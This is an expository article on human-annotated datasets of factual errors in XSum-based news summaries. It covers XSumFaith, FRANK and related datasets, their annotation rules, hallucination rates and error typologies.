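# Human annotation of factual errors in news summaries: the XSum-based datasets and how far their error rates can be compared

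## What do these datasets measure, and why are so many built on XSum?

Automatic text summarisation uses a computer program to condense a document into a shorter text that keeps its main content. From about 2020, several research groups published datasets in which people compared machine-written summaries of news articles with the articles themselves and marked whatever the articles did not support. Researchers use these marks to report how often a summariser makes errors and to test detectors, which automatically predict whether a summary is faithful to its article. Most of the influential datasets take their articles from XSum, a corpus of BBC news stories, and how its makers assembled it strongly affects what annotators find.

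### Fluent sentences that the article does not support

*Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) describes two broad approaches to summarisation. Extractive methods copy passages, usually whole sentences, from the source. Abstractive methods may use words that the source does not contain, as a person would. Copying large chunks keeps the grammar and facts mostly intact. Paraphrase and generalisation require the abstractive approach, which leaves more room for mistakes. In one of the paper's test articles, Muhammadu Buhari, the newly elected president of Nigeria, expected his government to thwart criminals and others adding to the country's instability. The baseline abstractive model produced a sentence in which his administration was confident that it could "destabilize nigeria's economy". The sentence is grammatical except for a placeholder where Buhari's name should be.

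Part of the reason lies in how these models learn. A neural summariser produces its output one word at a time, giving each candidate word a probability. In training it receives an article together with a reference summary, the human-written summary supplied with the corpus, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that the words of the reference become more probable. For a reference of T words, w₁ to w_T, the quantity to minimise is

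loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(wₜ | article, w₁ … wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1 to T.

The formula does not depend on whether the article supports a word. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) point out in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* that a model can therefore assign a high probability to text that contradicts its input.

The field's vocabulary is easier to follow with a short example, and *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) uses a three-sentence article. In it, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, five years after the 2014 outbreak. To produce the vaccine, scientists had to sequence the virus's DNA, identify possible vaccines and run successful trials. According to the last sentence, a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely to be ready in the year the article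 was written, although trials have begun.

A summary that says the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019 is faithful, because the article supports everything in it. The wording can differ from the article's, since Maynez and colleagues exempt paraphrases and anything a reader can infer from the article. A summary that dates the approval to 2014 contains a hallucination, which is content that the source article does not support. This hallucination is an intrinsic error, one that misuses or wrongly combines information found in the article, because the article gives 2014 as the year of the outbreak. Another of the incorrect summaries that Pagnoni and colleagues devised says that China started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. The article mentions trials but no country, so "China" is an extrinsic error, one that adds information the article does not contain.

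A statement is factual if it is true in the world, whether or not it appears in the article, so a summary can be factual without being faithful. Chinese developers did begin human trials of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, so the summary about China is unfaithful but true, which is called a factual hallucination. If it said Antarctica instead of China, it would be both unfaithful and false. A faithful summary can also be false if the article is mistaken. Papers use these terms loosely. Pagnoni and colleagues, for example, judge truth only against the article, so in their paper "factual" means faithful.

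### How a BBC opening line became a summary

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, wanted a corpus that would encourage abstractive summarization. Their task, "extreme summarization", is to write one sentence answering the question "What is the article about?". BBC web pages were a convenient source of such sentences. Each story starts with an introductory line, typically written by the article's author, and this line has its own label in the page's code, so a program can extract it. They collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017, removed the opening sentence from each, and used it as the reference summary of the remaining text. They randomly split the article-summary pairs into 204,045 for training, 11,332 for validation and 11,334 for testing.

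XSum's reference summaries are the first lines of news stories, which journalists did not write as summaries of the remaining text. Journalists expect people to read the first line before the rest, so they have no reason to repeat everything in it. One XSum reference reports that a light aircraft making an emergency landing on a Portuguese beach killed a man and a child. Without that line, the article begins by giving the location of "the incident" without having said what the incident was.

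Some facts disappear from the article when its opening line is removed to serve as the reference summary. Maynez and colleagues give the example of a story about Zac Goldsmith's selection as a candidate for mayor of London, where the reference summary contains the year 2016 and the remaining text does not. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, noticed that first names were often missing in the same way, which made it hard for human judges to tell when a summariser had made an error. They therefore put the reference summary back at the top of the article before judging began. As a result, a first name that occurs only in the opening line counts as supported in their data but as a hallucination in XSumFaith, the dataset of Maynez and colleagues. Such gaps between summary and article are common, as Maynez and colleagues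 found unsupported content in roughly three quarters of the reference summaries they checked.

This affects the models as well as the annotators. If the reference contains "2016", the loss falls when the model makes "2016" more probable, even though the article offers no basis for it. From some 200,000 training pairs, a model can learn to supply full names, job titles and dates, and it will do so for new articles too. *Hallucinated but Factual!* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) shows a summary that correctly introduces "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker" where the article has only "Mr Juncker". *On Improving Summarization Factual Consistency from Natural Language Feedback* (Liu, Deb and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which the summary names the nature programme *Planet Earth II* but the article describes it without its title. The annotator recorded an error and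 deleted the name.

Some experimental evidence supports attributing models' factual errors to XSum's reference summaries. In *Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization*, Goyal and Durrett (2021) used a detector to find unsupported words in XSum's training summaries and excluded those words from the loss, so the model was not trained to predict them. They compared this model with one trained on the same 50,000 examples without the filtering. Seven crowd workers judged each summary for a sample of 50 articles, and they rated the filtered model's summaries higher. This result is consistent with the explanation, though the sample was small and the detector imperfect.

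### The contrast with CNN/DailyMail

The other widely used news corpus, CNN/DailyMail, combines about 93,000 articles from CNN with 220,000 from the Daily Mail. Both publishers put bullet-point highlights alongside their stories, and the bullets strung together serve as the reference summary. Researchers first used the collection for question answering and adapted it to summarisation later. Here the full article survives, since the highlights were never part of its text. Narayan and colleagues compared the two halves of this corpus with XSum:

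| Corpus | Words per article | Words per summary | Sentences per summary | Summary words not in the article | Two-word sequences not in the article |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 761 | 46 | 3.6 | 17% | 54% |
| DailyMail | 653 | 55 | 3.9 | 17% | 54% |
| XSum | 431 | 23 | 1.0 | 36% | 83% |

CNN/DailyMail summaries stay so close to their articles that copying works well. See and colleagues found that taking the first three sentences of each article outscored their best abstractive model on ROUGE, the standard measure of word overlap with the reference. Copying works poorly on XSum. Narayan and colleagues took the first remaining sentence of each article and scored 1.6 out of 100 for overlapping two-word sequences, compared with 11.1 for the opening sentences of CNN articles and 18.4 for those of the DailyMail. Even choosing the single sentence that best matched the reference raised the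 XSum score only to 8.8.

A summariser for XSum therefore has to reword, which gives it many chances to make errors and makes the corpus attractive to people who study them. Maynez and colleagues also chose XSum because one sentence is easier to annotate than a set of story highlights. They argued that if hallucination is a problem on XSum, it must also be a problem for longer summaries, which require the model to keep track of more text.

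Results from XSum are a poor guide to news summarisation in general, because longer summaries may well contain errors, but not necessarily the same ones. Goyal and Durrett found that models trained on CNN/DailyMail rarely invented material and mostly went wrong when compressing or fusing sentences. One such summary placed two boys in critical condition "at the U.S. Virgin Islands", when they were in hospital after a trip there. The best detector that Goyal and Durrett trained on human annotations of XSum reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on XSum and no more than 55.9% on CNN/DailyMail. Balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones, so guessing scores 50%.

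### The summarisers

Six systems account for nearly all the machine-written summaries in the XSum-based datasets. The oldest is the pointer-generator network (PtGen) of See and colleagues, a recurrent network that processes the article word by word. For each word of the summary, it can either generate a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the article. TConvS2S, which Narayan and colleagues published along with XSum, uses stacked convolutional layers, which combine neighbouring words, and information about the article's topics.

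TransS2S and BertS2S are both Transformers, models that use a mechanism called attention to draw on other words when representing each word. TransS2S starts with random weights and learns only from XSum, while BertS2S starts with the weights of BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of general text (pre-training), and is then trained on XSum (fine-tuning).

BART and PEGASUS follow the same two stages, but their pre-training is better suited to producing text. In *BART*, Lewis, Liu and colleagues (2019) corrupted passages of text and trained a Transformer to reconstruct the originals. In *PEGASUS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2019) removed whole sentences from web pages and news articles and trained the model to regenerate them from the remaining text. They chose the sentences that shared the most words with the rest of the document because they expected these to be the important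 ones, which would make the task resemble summarising.

General-purpose language models have now replaced all six. In *Understanding Factual Errors in Summarization*, Tang, Goyal and colleagues (2022) already classed the pointer-generator as out of date, and their 2023 revision cited evidence that people preferred GPT-3's summaries to those of fine-tuned models such as BART and PEGASUS. The annotated summaries are still used to test detectors. Tang and colleagues pooled nine datasets and used them to test nine detectors, four of which relied on ChatGPT's judgement. A detector may do well on such tests by catching the crude errors of old models but miss the subtler errors of new ones.

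### The XSum-based datasets

These datasets were built for different purposes. Maynez and colleagues wanted to measure how common hallucination was. Pagnoni and colleagues built FRANK to compare detectors by the type of error they catch. Wang and colleagues collected human judgements to test QAGS, which detects errors by answering the same questions from the article and the summary and comparing the answers. Cao, Dong and Cheung made XEnt to separate hallucinations that are factually correct from those that are not. Cao and Wang (2021), in *CLIFF*, studied the errors of BART and PEGASUS so that they could imitate them in training data. Liu and colleagues collected corrections in DeFacto to teach models to repair summaries.

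The datasets also vary in size. XSumFaith covers 500 articles, each with four machine summaries and the reference summary. The XSum part of FRANK covers 250 articles, with summaries from the same four models. Goyal and Durrett annotated 100 BART summaries. QAGS-XSum has 239 summaries. XEnt has 800, which contain 2,838 named entities, such as people, places and dates. CLIFF has 300 XSum summaries, two for each of 150 articles, and DeFacto has 2,561.

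The annotation unit is the piece of text that receives a label. In the summary that dates the Ebola vaccine to 2014, an annotator who labels spans marks the year as wrong. An annotator who labels entities does the same and also marks the FDA as correct. An annotator who labels sentences marks the whole sentence as wrong. XSum summaries are normally one sentence long, so a sentence label also applies to the whole summary. Several of the teams recruited annotators through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks.

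| Dataset | Year | Summarisers | Annotation unit | Annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSumFaith, Maynez and colleagues | 2020 | PtGen, TConvS2S, TransS2S, BertS2S; also the reference summaries | Span | Three trained annotators per summary |
| QAGS-XSum, Wang and colleagues | 2020 | BART | Sentence | Three Mechanical Turk workers per summary |
| FRANK (XSum part), Pagnoni and colleagues | 2021 | PtGen, TConvS2S, TransS2S, BertS2S | Sentence | Three Mechanical Turk workers per sentence |
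| Goyal and Durrett | 2021 | BART | Span | The two authors |
| XEnt, Cao and colleagues | 2021 | BART | Named entity | Two coauthors and three graduate students |
| CLIFF (XSum part), Cao and Wang | 2021 | BART, PEGASUS | Span | Two experienced annotators |
| DeFacto, Liu and colleagues | 2022 | PEGASUS | Whole summary | One Mechanical Turk worker for most summaries, three for 100 of them |

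## How does XSumFaith mark hallucinated words?

XSumFaith records the exact words in each summary that annotators could not trace to the article. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set. They paired each article with its reference summary and with summaries from four systems (PtGen, TConvS2S, TransS2S and BertS2S), and three annotators read each of the 2,500 pairs. Maynez and colleagues left out a fifth system, a fine-tuned GPT model, because it scored so poorly on automatic measures.

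### The marking procedure

The annotators were fluent in English, and Maynez and colleagues trained them for the task. In two pilot studies, using articles that are not in the final data, they practised telling intrinsic from extrinsic errors and judging whether a summary was true. TensorFlow's catalogue page for the released data, *xsum_factuality*, describes the judgements as crowdsourced, which could mislead readers into thinking the annotators were untrained.

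Annotators read each article and its summary, and highlighted every word or run of words in the summary that the article did not support. They then labelled each highlighted span as intrinsic or extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues gave them strict instructions to assess only hallucination, not the quality of the summary.

In a separate task on poor writing, annotators saw the summary without the article and marked words that were repetitive or made it incoherent. All three annotators agreed on at least one incoherent word in 20.3% of PtGen's summaries, 9.5% of BertS2S's and 0.8% of the reference summaries.

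### An article about Zac Goldsmith

The worked example is an article about Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative MP who has just won his party's online primary for the London mayoral election with 70% of 9,227 votes. Labour's Sadiq Khan is his likely main rival, and Boris Johnson is the current mayor. The article also mentions that Goldsmith hopes to win over supporters of UKIP, another party.

BertS2S's summary is "Zac Goldsmith has been chosen to contest the London mayoral election", and the article supports all of it. TConvS2S produced nearly the same statement but described Goldsmith as a "Former London mayoral candidate". The article is about a mayoral candidate but gives no sign that he had stood before, so Maynez and colleagues class the phrase as an intrinsic error. They also class TransS2S's description of Khan as a "Former London mayor" as an intrinsic error.

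PtGen's summary begins "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London". "Nigel" is an extrinsic error because the name does not occur in the article. It probably came from Nigel Farage, UKIP's leader at the time. An annotator could reasonably label "UKIP leader" as intrinsic, because the party appears in the article, or as extrinsic, because the article contains nothing about who leads it.

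PtGen's summary scored 45.7 out of 100 for single-word overlap with the reference, even though it got the man's first name, his party and the result wrong. The TransS2S summary scored 35.3 and the BertS2S summary 66.7.

### When annotators disagree

Three people rarely highlight exactly the same words, so the dataset needs an aggregation rule. Maynez and colleagues count a summary as hallucinated if it contains at least one word that all three annotators marked. If M₁, M₂ and M₃ are the sets of words that the three annotators marked, the condition is

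M₁ ∩ M₂ ∩ M₃ ≠ ∅.

A summary counts as containing an intrinsic error only if all three annotators labelled the same word as intrinsic, and the same rule applies to extrinsic errors. A summary with no unanimously marked word counts as faithful.

If one annotator highlights all of "Former London mayoral candidate" and the other two highlight only "Former", the summary counts as hallucinated because all three marked "Former". If one of the three highlights nothing, it counts as faithful, even though the other two objected to it. It also counts as faithful if each annotator objects to a different word. A summary with one wrong word counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

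The unanimity rule therefore gives lower error rates than the alternatives. A later stage of the study, in which annotators judged whether hallucinated summaries were true, suggests how much lower. Maynez and colleagues sent 1,869 of the 2,000 machine summaries to that stage, describing them as marked with at least one hallucination. Only about 1,531 have a word that every annotator marked. They do not explain the difference, but they probably included any summary that at least one annotator had marked. If so, counting any annotator's mark instead of requiring unanimity would raise the share of machine summaries with a hallucination from 77% to 93%.

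The released files give the start, end and type of each span and an identifier for the annotator, so anyone can apply a different rule, and researchers who reuse the data have done so. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, examined the version in TRUE, a benchmark that reduces several datasets to yes-or-no labels. In that version, 10.6% of the summaries are labelled consistent with their articles, compared with 23% under the original rule. Different annotators also change the outcome. Tang and colleagues found 98 summaries with opposite labels in XSumFaith and FRANK.

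### The results

The table gives the percentage of each system's 500 summaries that contain each type of error under the unanimity rule.

| Source of summary | Intrinsic error | Extrinsic error | Either (hallucinated) | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 24.7 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 21.5 |
| TransS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 20.7 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 26.9 |
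| Reference summary | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 23.1 |

The intrinsic and extrinsic columns add up to more than the combined rate because 8% to 11% of the summaries from each of the four systems contain both types. The columns are easy to confuse. Cao and colleagues, for instance, cite Maynez and colleagues as finding hallucinations in 64.1% of the BERT-based model's summaries, but that is the rate of extrinsic errors alone, and the overall rate is 73.1%.

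Extrinsic errors are more than three times as common as intrinsic ones in every system's summaries. The differences between systems are much smaller. BertS2S produces the most faithful summaries, which Maynez and colleagues attribute to pre-training, but its lead over PtGen is 2.2 percentage points, or 11 summaries out of 500. In their significance tests at the 1% level, PtGen and TConvS2S were the only two systems that differed from each other on extrinsic errors. On intrinsic errors, the reference summaries differed from all four systems.

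PtGen's errors usually cover more of the sentence than BertS2S's, which is visible in the span marks but not in the rates per summary. PtGen has slightly fewer summaries with extrinsic errors (63.3% against 64.1%), but its marked spans average 8.5 words, compared with 6.1 for BertS2S. Adding up all three annotators' marks, Maynez and colleagues counted 12,075 extrinsic words in PtGen's summaries and 9,302 in BertS2S's.

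### Checking whether hallucinations are true

Maynez and colleagues argue that true additions are acceptable if they make a better summary. To find out how many of the 1,869 hallucinated summaries were true, they gave annotators the summaries with their source articles and let them consult outside sources such as Wikipedia and Google Search. Three annotators judged each summary true or false. A summary counted as false if it contradicted its article, and as true only if the annotator found evidence for everything in it.

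One summary, from the GPT system, referred to the bid of "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin" to become Labour's candidate in the 2016 London mayoral election. Readers can't tell from the article whether such a person exists, but a search shows that no Conservative MP of that name sought the Labour candidacy. The year is correct but doesn't appear in the article, so on its own it would be a factual hallucination. However, the verdict applies to the whole sentence, which is false, so the results understate how many individual additions are true.

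The study again required unanimity, so a summary counted as factual only if all three annotators judged it true. If annotators disagreed about whether a word was supported, the summary could still count as faithful, but if they disagreed about whether a hallucinated summary was true, it counted as an error. They rarely disagreed about truth, so counting these cases as errors probably changes the figures only slightly.

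| Summariser | Hallucinated (% of all summaries) | Hallucinated but judged true (% of all summaries) | Share of hallucinated summaries not judged true |
|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 75.3 | 2.6 | 96.5% |
| TConvS2S | 78.5 | 5.4 | 93.1% |
| TransS2S | 79.3 | 4.6 | 94.2% |
| BertS2S | 73.1 | 7.8 | 89.3% |
| All four | 76.6 | 5.1 | 93.3% |

The last column follows from the other two. For BertS2S, 7.8 of the 73.1 percentage points were true, which is 10.7%, leaving 89.3%.

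Maynez and colleagues write that over 90% of extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous, which is correct for the four systems together (about 94%). They also write that over 90% of BertS2S's hallucinations were erroneous, but the figure is just under 90% in the full results in their appendix, whether one counts all of its hallucinated summaries or only those with extrinsic errors.

BertS2S produced 39 summaries that were unfaithful but true, compared with 13 for PtGen. Maynez and colleagues suggest that BertS2S learned background knowledge in pre-training. Together, the faithful summaries and the unfaithful but true ones make up 34.7% of BertS2S's summaries and 27.3% of PtGen's, so BertS2S has a clearer advantage when true additions are allowed.

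### What the reference summaries teach a model

The reference summaries have a hallucination rate of 76.9%, in the middle of the range for the machine summaries. Maynez and colleagues did not fact-check them because they assumed the journalists' statements were true. A summariser that imitates the journalists makes additions without any reporting behind them, and most of these are false.

Since XSum's split is random, the training references are probably similar to those in the test set. At the test set's rate, about 157,000 of the 204,045 training summaries would contain something that a model cannot learn from the article. Models' imitation of the references explains extrinsic errors better than intrinsic ones. Only 7.4% of the references contain an intrinsic error, against 17% to 20% of the machine summaries, and Maynez and colleagues attribute this gap to how poorly the models capture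 the article as a whole.

In *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) examined what kind of content was unsupported in the same 500 references. They found extrinsic errors involving named entities in 35.9% of the references and involving numbers or quantities in 18.2%. Since 73.1% have some extrinsic error, at least 19% must have extrinsic errors only in other kinds of words, which a check of names and numbers would miss.

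Chen and colleagues also showed how unsupported references distort automatic scores. Their program replaced suspect names and numbers in BART's summaries with others of the same kind from the article. In a sample of 95 changed summaries, expert annotators judged 59.5% faithful, up from 23.8% before the changes. The share with intrinsic errors also rose, from 1.7% to 29.1%, because the program often chose the wrong replacement. Yet the changed summaries scored lower on ROUGE than the originals (36.6 against 38.6). Chen and colleagues attribute this to BART sometimes reproducing part of a hallucination in the reference, since the matching words raise its score.

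Later checks of the references also found that unsupported content is common, but their rates differ. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, examined 200 XSum references and found that 54% contained key entities or facts missing from the article, compared with 18% for CNN/DailyMail. Two of them labelled each reference independently, agreed on 73% of the XSum sample, and settled the rest by discussion with the third. Their 54% is well below XSumFaith's 76.9%, and the sample is too large for chance to explain the gap. They gave each reference a single label for its main characteristic, whereas XSumFaith counts a reference as hallucinated if it has even one unsupported word.

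Guo, Clavel and colleagues (2022), in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency*, used three detectors instead of annotators, and all three rated XSum's references far less consistent with their articles than CNN/DailyMail's. Part of that difference arises because CNN/DailyMail summaries copy more from their articles, and detectors tend to score copied text highly. Their XSum example is easier to interpret. The article begins "Archibald, 22, dominated the event", and only the reference identifies her as Katie Archibald and the event as the omnium at the European Track Championships in Paris.

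Like XSum, the newer corpus XL-Sum takes its summaries from the introductions to BBC stories. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) reports that these reference summaries were significantly less accurate than high-quality news summaries that people were asked to write.

Experiments that change a model's training references give the best evidence of how those references affect it. In the experiment described earlier, Goyal and Durrett excluded unsupported words from training, and the average share of crowd workers who judged a summary factual rose from 37.4% to 46.5%, still less than half. However, both models started from a version of BART already fine-tuned on unfiltered XSum, so the filtering could only weaken an existing tendency to produce unsupported words.

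Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) ran a cleaner test in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, without retraining the model. They asked Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, to summarise 100 XSum articles, and three Mechanical Turk workers rated each summary faithful or unfaithful. The average score was 0.97 out of 1. It fell to 0.77 when the prompt included five XSum articles and their reference summaries as examples. The same change on CNN/DailyMail made almost no difference (0.99 to 0.98). The XSum references themselves scored 0.37, below the 0.57 for PEGASUS, which was trained on thousands of them. These scores average individual votes, so they are not directly comparable with rates that require annotators to agree unanimously.

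### Spans that cover the whole sentence

Whether annotators marked a summary is more reliable than which words they marked. Cao and colleagues observed that annotators often highlighted an entire summary when it failed to capture the meaning of the article. Some summaries have no obvious place for a highlight to begin or end, such as one from TConvS2S in which a coal mine in South Yorkshire collapses as a result of the loss of a coal mine.

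Marking a whole sentence as hallucinated also marks its correct words. If an annotator highlights all of TransS2S's summary about Sadiq Khan, for example, "Sadiq Khan" and "London" are marked as hallucinated, although both are in the article. This is a problem for anyone who converts the spans into labels for individual words or names. When Cao and colleagues did so to test their own detector, they discarded any entity that was inside an extrinsic span but also appeared in the article. This avoids labelling correct names as errors, but it can also discard a name that the summary uses wrongly.

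Whole-sentence marks also affect the rate per summary. Such a mark overlaps with every other mark, so if one annotator highlights everything, the summary counts as hallucinated as soon as the other two agree on a single word. Without that mark, the summary would count as faithful if two annotators pointed to different faults.

Tang and colleagues found whole-sentence error spans often enough to create separate categories for them when they combined XSumFaith with other datasets. Of 1,138 XSum summaries with only one type of error, most of them from older systems, 214 (19%) had an error covering the entire sentence. Where a summary had several annotators, these figures include only errors that more than one of them marked.

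Even so, the spans carry information that a single label per summary lacks. Goyal and Durrett's best detector, which judges each grammatical link between two words, reached a balanced accuracy of 78.7% on XSum when trained with the span marks in 2,000 of XSumFaith's summaries, but 70.9% with only a yes-or-no label for each summary. Finding the exact words was harder. The detector flagged 75% of the words that annotators had marked, but 42% of the words it flagged were unmarked.

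## How do annotation schemes sort errors into types?

XSumFaith separates errors that misuse the article from errors that add to it, but its labels do not distinguish a wrong name from a wrong verb or a wrong date. Pagnoni and colleagues wanted FRANK to make those distinctions so that developers could see what kinds of mistake each summariser makes. They also expected clear categories to help people agree on whether a summary contains an error. Goyal and Durrett published a second typology in the same year that divides errors differently.

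### FRANK's seven categories

Three of the categories come from frame semantics, a linguistic theory that represents each event, relation or state as a predicate with its participants. In "the FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019", the predicate is "approved". The FDA and the vaccine are core participants, because an approval needs someone who approves and something to approve. The year is an additional detail. In a predicate error, the event or relation is wrong. In an entity error, a core participant or one of its attributes is wrong, or two participants have swapped roles. In a circumstance error, an additional detail such as time, place or manner is wrong.

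Two categories concern discourse, the way statements connect. A coreference error is a pronoun or similar expression that refers to the wrong thing or to nothing. A discourse link error is a mistake in the order of events or in how statements are connected, for example as cause and effect.

The remaining two error types cover statements that a reader cannot verify from the article. An out-of-article error adds information the article does not contain. Pagnoni and colleagues equate this type with what Maynez and colleagues call extrinsic hallucinations. A grammatical error leaves a sentence too garbled to have a clear meaning, so minor slips do not count.

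The table gives an incorrect summary for each category, adapted from Pagnoni and colleagues' examples about the Ebola article.

| Level | Category | Incorrect summary |
|---|---|---|
| Frame | Predicate | The FDA rejected the Ebola vaccine in 2019. |
| Frame | Entity | The FDA approved the COVID-19 vaccine in 2019. |
| Frame | Circumstance | The FDA approved the Ebola vaccine in 2014. |
| Discourse | Coreference | The first Ebola vaccine won approval in 2019. They say a COVID-19 vaccine is unlikely this year. |
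| Discourse | Discourse link | To make the vaccine, scientists must run successful trials and then sequence the virus's DNA. |
| Verifiability | Out of article | China has started trials of the COVID-19 vaccine. |
| Verifiability | Grammatical | The Ebola vaccine accepted have already started. |

In the coreference example, "they" has nothing to refer to, because the summary never mentions the scientists. In the discourse link example, every step is in the article, but the summary puts them in the wrong order.

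Some errors fit two of the definitions. In an entity error, the summary states a relation from the article but gives it the wrong participant. An out-of-article error can be an entity the article never mentions. If a summary says the European Medicines Agency approved the Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the article reports the approval but never mentions the agency, either label is defensible.

FRANK's annotators had trouble with a similar boundary. When two annotators chose a predicate error and the third disagreed, the third often chose out-of-article. The same happened to a lesser degree with circumstance errors. Pagnoni and colleagues attribute this to different judgements about whether a reader can verify a relation from the article.

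### How Mechanical Turk workers applied the categories

Pagnoni and colleagues collected annotations for summaries of 250 XSum articles, each summarised by four systems, and 250 CNN/DailyMail articles, each summarised by five. This gave 2,250 summaries containing 4,942 sentences. Three Mechanical Turk workers judged each sentence, which was highlighted within the whole summary so that they could notice errors spanning several sentences. Each worker first decided whether the sentence was faithful to the article. The worker chose an error category only if it was not, and could choose more than one if the sentence had several errors. In an earlier pilot, annotators had rated whole summaries on a scale, but agreement was lower and the ratings did not show where the errors were.

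The instructions did not assume any knowledge of linguistics. New workers completed a tutorial that corrected them when they chose the wrong category. They then took a qualification test with at least one error of every type and needed a score of 85% to pass.

Pagnoni and colleagues kept checking workers during the annotation. For every article, workers had to identify which of three entities did not appear in it. The researchers also added sentences with deliberate errors to the end of some summaries. They made these by negating a statement, swapping a pronoun, scrambling the words or taking a sentence from a different article. They blocked anyone who failed the entity question or caught fewer than half of the altered sentences. They paid 50% above the average American minimum wage, with bonuses for good scores on the checks. Fewer than 10% of workers were blocked with the bonuses, compared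 with 30% without them.

A sentence counts as wrong if at least two of the three workers found an error in it, and a summary counts as wrong if any of its sentences does. This requires less agreement than XSumFaith's unanimity rule. Pagnoni and colleagues left out sentences for which all three workers chose different categories. If one worker calls a sentence an entity error, another a predicate error and the third an out-of-article error, the sentence is excluded even though all three agree that it is wrong. The results therefore omit some of the sentences that were hardest to classify.

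### Which types of error are most common?

The table gives the percentage of each system's incorrect summaries that contain each type of error. A summary can contain several types, so rows can add up to more than 100%. Among the CNN/DailyMail systems, Seq2Seq is a basic recurrent network, Bottom-Up is a pointer-generator that first selects phrases to copy, and BERTSum builds on BERT.

| Corpus and system | Predicate | Entity | Circumstance | Coreference | Discourse link | Out of article | Grammatical |
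|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum: PtGen | 16 | 28 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 34 | 13 |
| XSum: TConvS2S | 10 | 24 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 45 | 1 |
| XSum: TransS2S | 10 | 32 | 15 | 0 | 0 | 44 | 1 |
| XSum: BertS2S | 10 | 25 | 23 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| CNN/DailyMail: Seq2Seq | 11 | 46 | 13 | 15 | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| CNN/DailyMail: PtGen | 4 | 46 | 0 | 39 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| CNN/DailyMail: Bottom-Up | 6 | 56 | 6 | 17 | 9 | 6 | 21 |
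| CNN/DailyMail: BERTSum | 10 | 37 | 10 | 23 | 3 | 13 | 10 |
| CNN/DailyMail: BART | 4 | 25 | 8 | 33 | 4 | 17 | 17 |

Out-of-article errors are the most common type for every system on XSum, followed by entity errors. This is consistent with models learning to add names and details from the corpus's reference summaries. There are almost no discourse errors because the summaries are one sentence long.

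Pagnoni and colleagues name entity and coreference errors as the most frequent types on CNN/DailyMail. Coreference errors are only narrowly second, since grammatical errors outnumber them for Seq2Seq and Bottom-Up. Coreference errors are the most frequent type only for BART, and their lead over entity errors there is about five summaries out of about 60 incorrect ones.

Coreference errors may be more common than these figures suggest, because readers often miss them. When two workers marked a coreference error and the third disagreed, the third saw no error at all in 69.7% of cases. Pagnoni and colleagues also noticed this in the tutorials. Someone who has just read the article knows who "they" are and can easily miss that the summary never introduces them. Workers kept overlooking such cases even though the instructions described them explicitly.

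Workers could nearly always find a category to choose, and put only about 1% of errors in "other". Pagnoni and colleagues take this as evidence that the typology is complete, but a category as broad as out-of-article makes it easier to find one, and two workers might still choose different categories for the same error.

### Goyal and Durrett's typology

Goyal and Durrett based their categories on the grammatical role of the wrong words, which they thought would be more useful for improving training data and summarisers than a typology based on how errors affect readers. They illustrate the categories with an article about an Australian court case in which a regulator accused Apple of misleading customers about the iPad's 4G capabilities. Apple's lawyer is Paul Anastassiou, and Telstra operates the country's 4G network.

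- **Entity errors** affect names, quantities and dates. "Paul Telstra" is intrinsic because it joins parts of two names from the article. A name that does not occur in the article would be extrinsic.
- **Event errors** are false claims about what happened. A press conference that the article does not mention is extrinsic. It is intrinsic to write that the lawyer had never claimed the iPad would work on the network, because the article attributes this to Apple.
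- **Noun-phrase errors** affect other descriptions, usually through a wrong modifier. The error is extrinsic if the modifier is new and intrinsic if it belongs to something else in the article.
- **Other errors** include ungrammatical text, repeated words and passages with too much wrong to classify. Goyal and Durrett did not divide these into intrinsic and extrinsic.

The two authors highlighted each error in their 100 BART summaries of XSum articles and gave it a type. Of the errors, 60% were extrinsic and 40% intrinsic. They attribute the extrinsic errors to unsupported content in XSum's reference summaries, and most of the intrinsic ones to BART combining information from distant parts of an article. Because these percentages are shares of the errors found, they do not show how often BART makes a mistake.

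The split is also based on few errors. *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025) reports 61 errors in Tang and colleagues' version of this data, which contains the 100 XSum summaries and 50 from CNN/DailyMail, so reclassifying six XSum errors would move the XSum split by about ten percentage points or more.

### One summary under both typologies

The differences are easier to see in an invented summary of the Ebola article: "FDA chief Anna Reed approved an experimental COVID-19 vaccine in 2014 and ordered more doses." The article does not mention Anna Reed, an experimental vaccine or an order for doses, and 2014 is the year of the Ebola outbreak, not of an approval.

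| Words in the summary | FRANK | Goyal and Durrett |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Reed | Out of article, or entity | Entity, extrinsic |
| experimental | Entity (wrong attribute), or out of article | Noun phrase, extrinsic |
| COVID-19 | Entity | Event, intrinsic |
| in 2014 | Circumstance | Event, intrinsic |
| ordered more doses | Out of article | Event, extrinsic |

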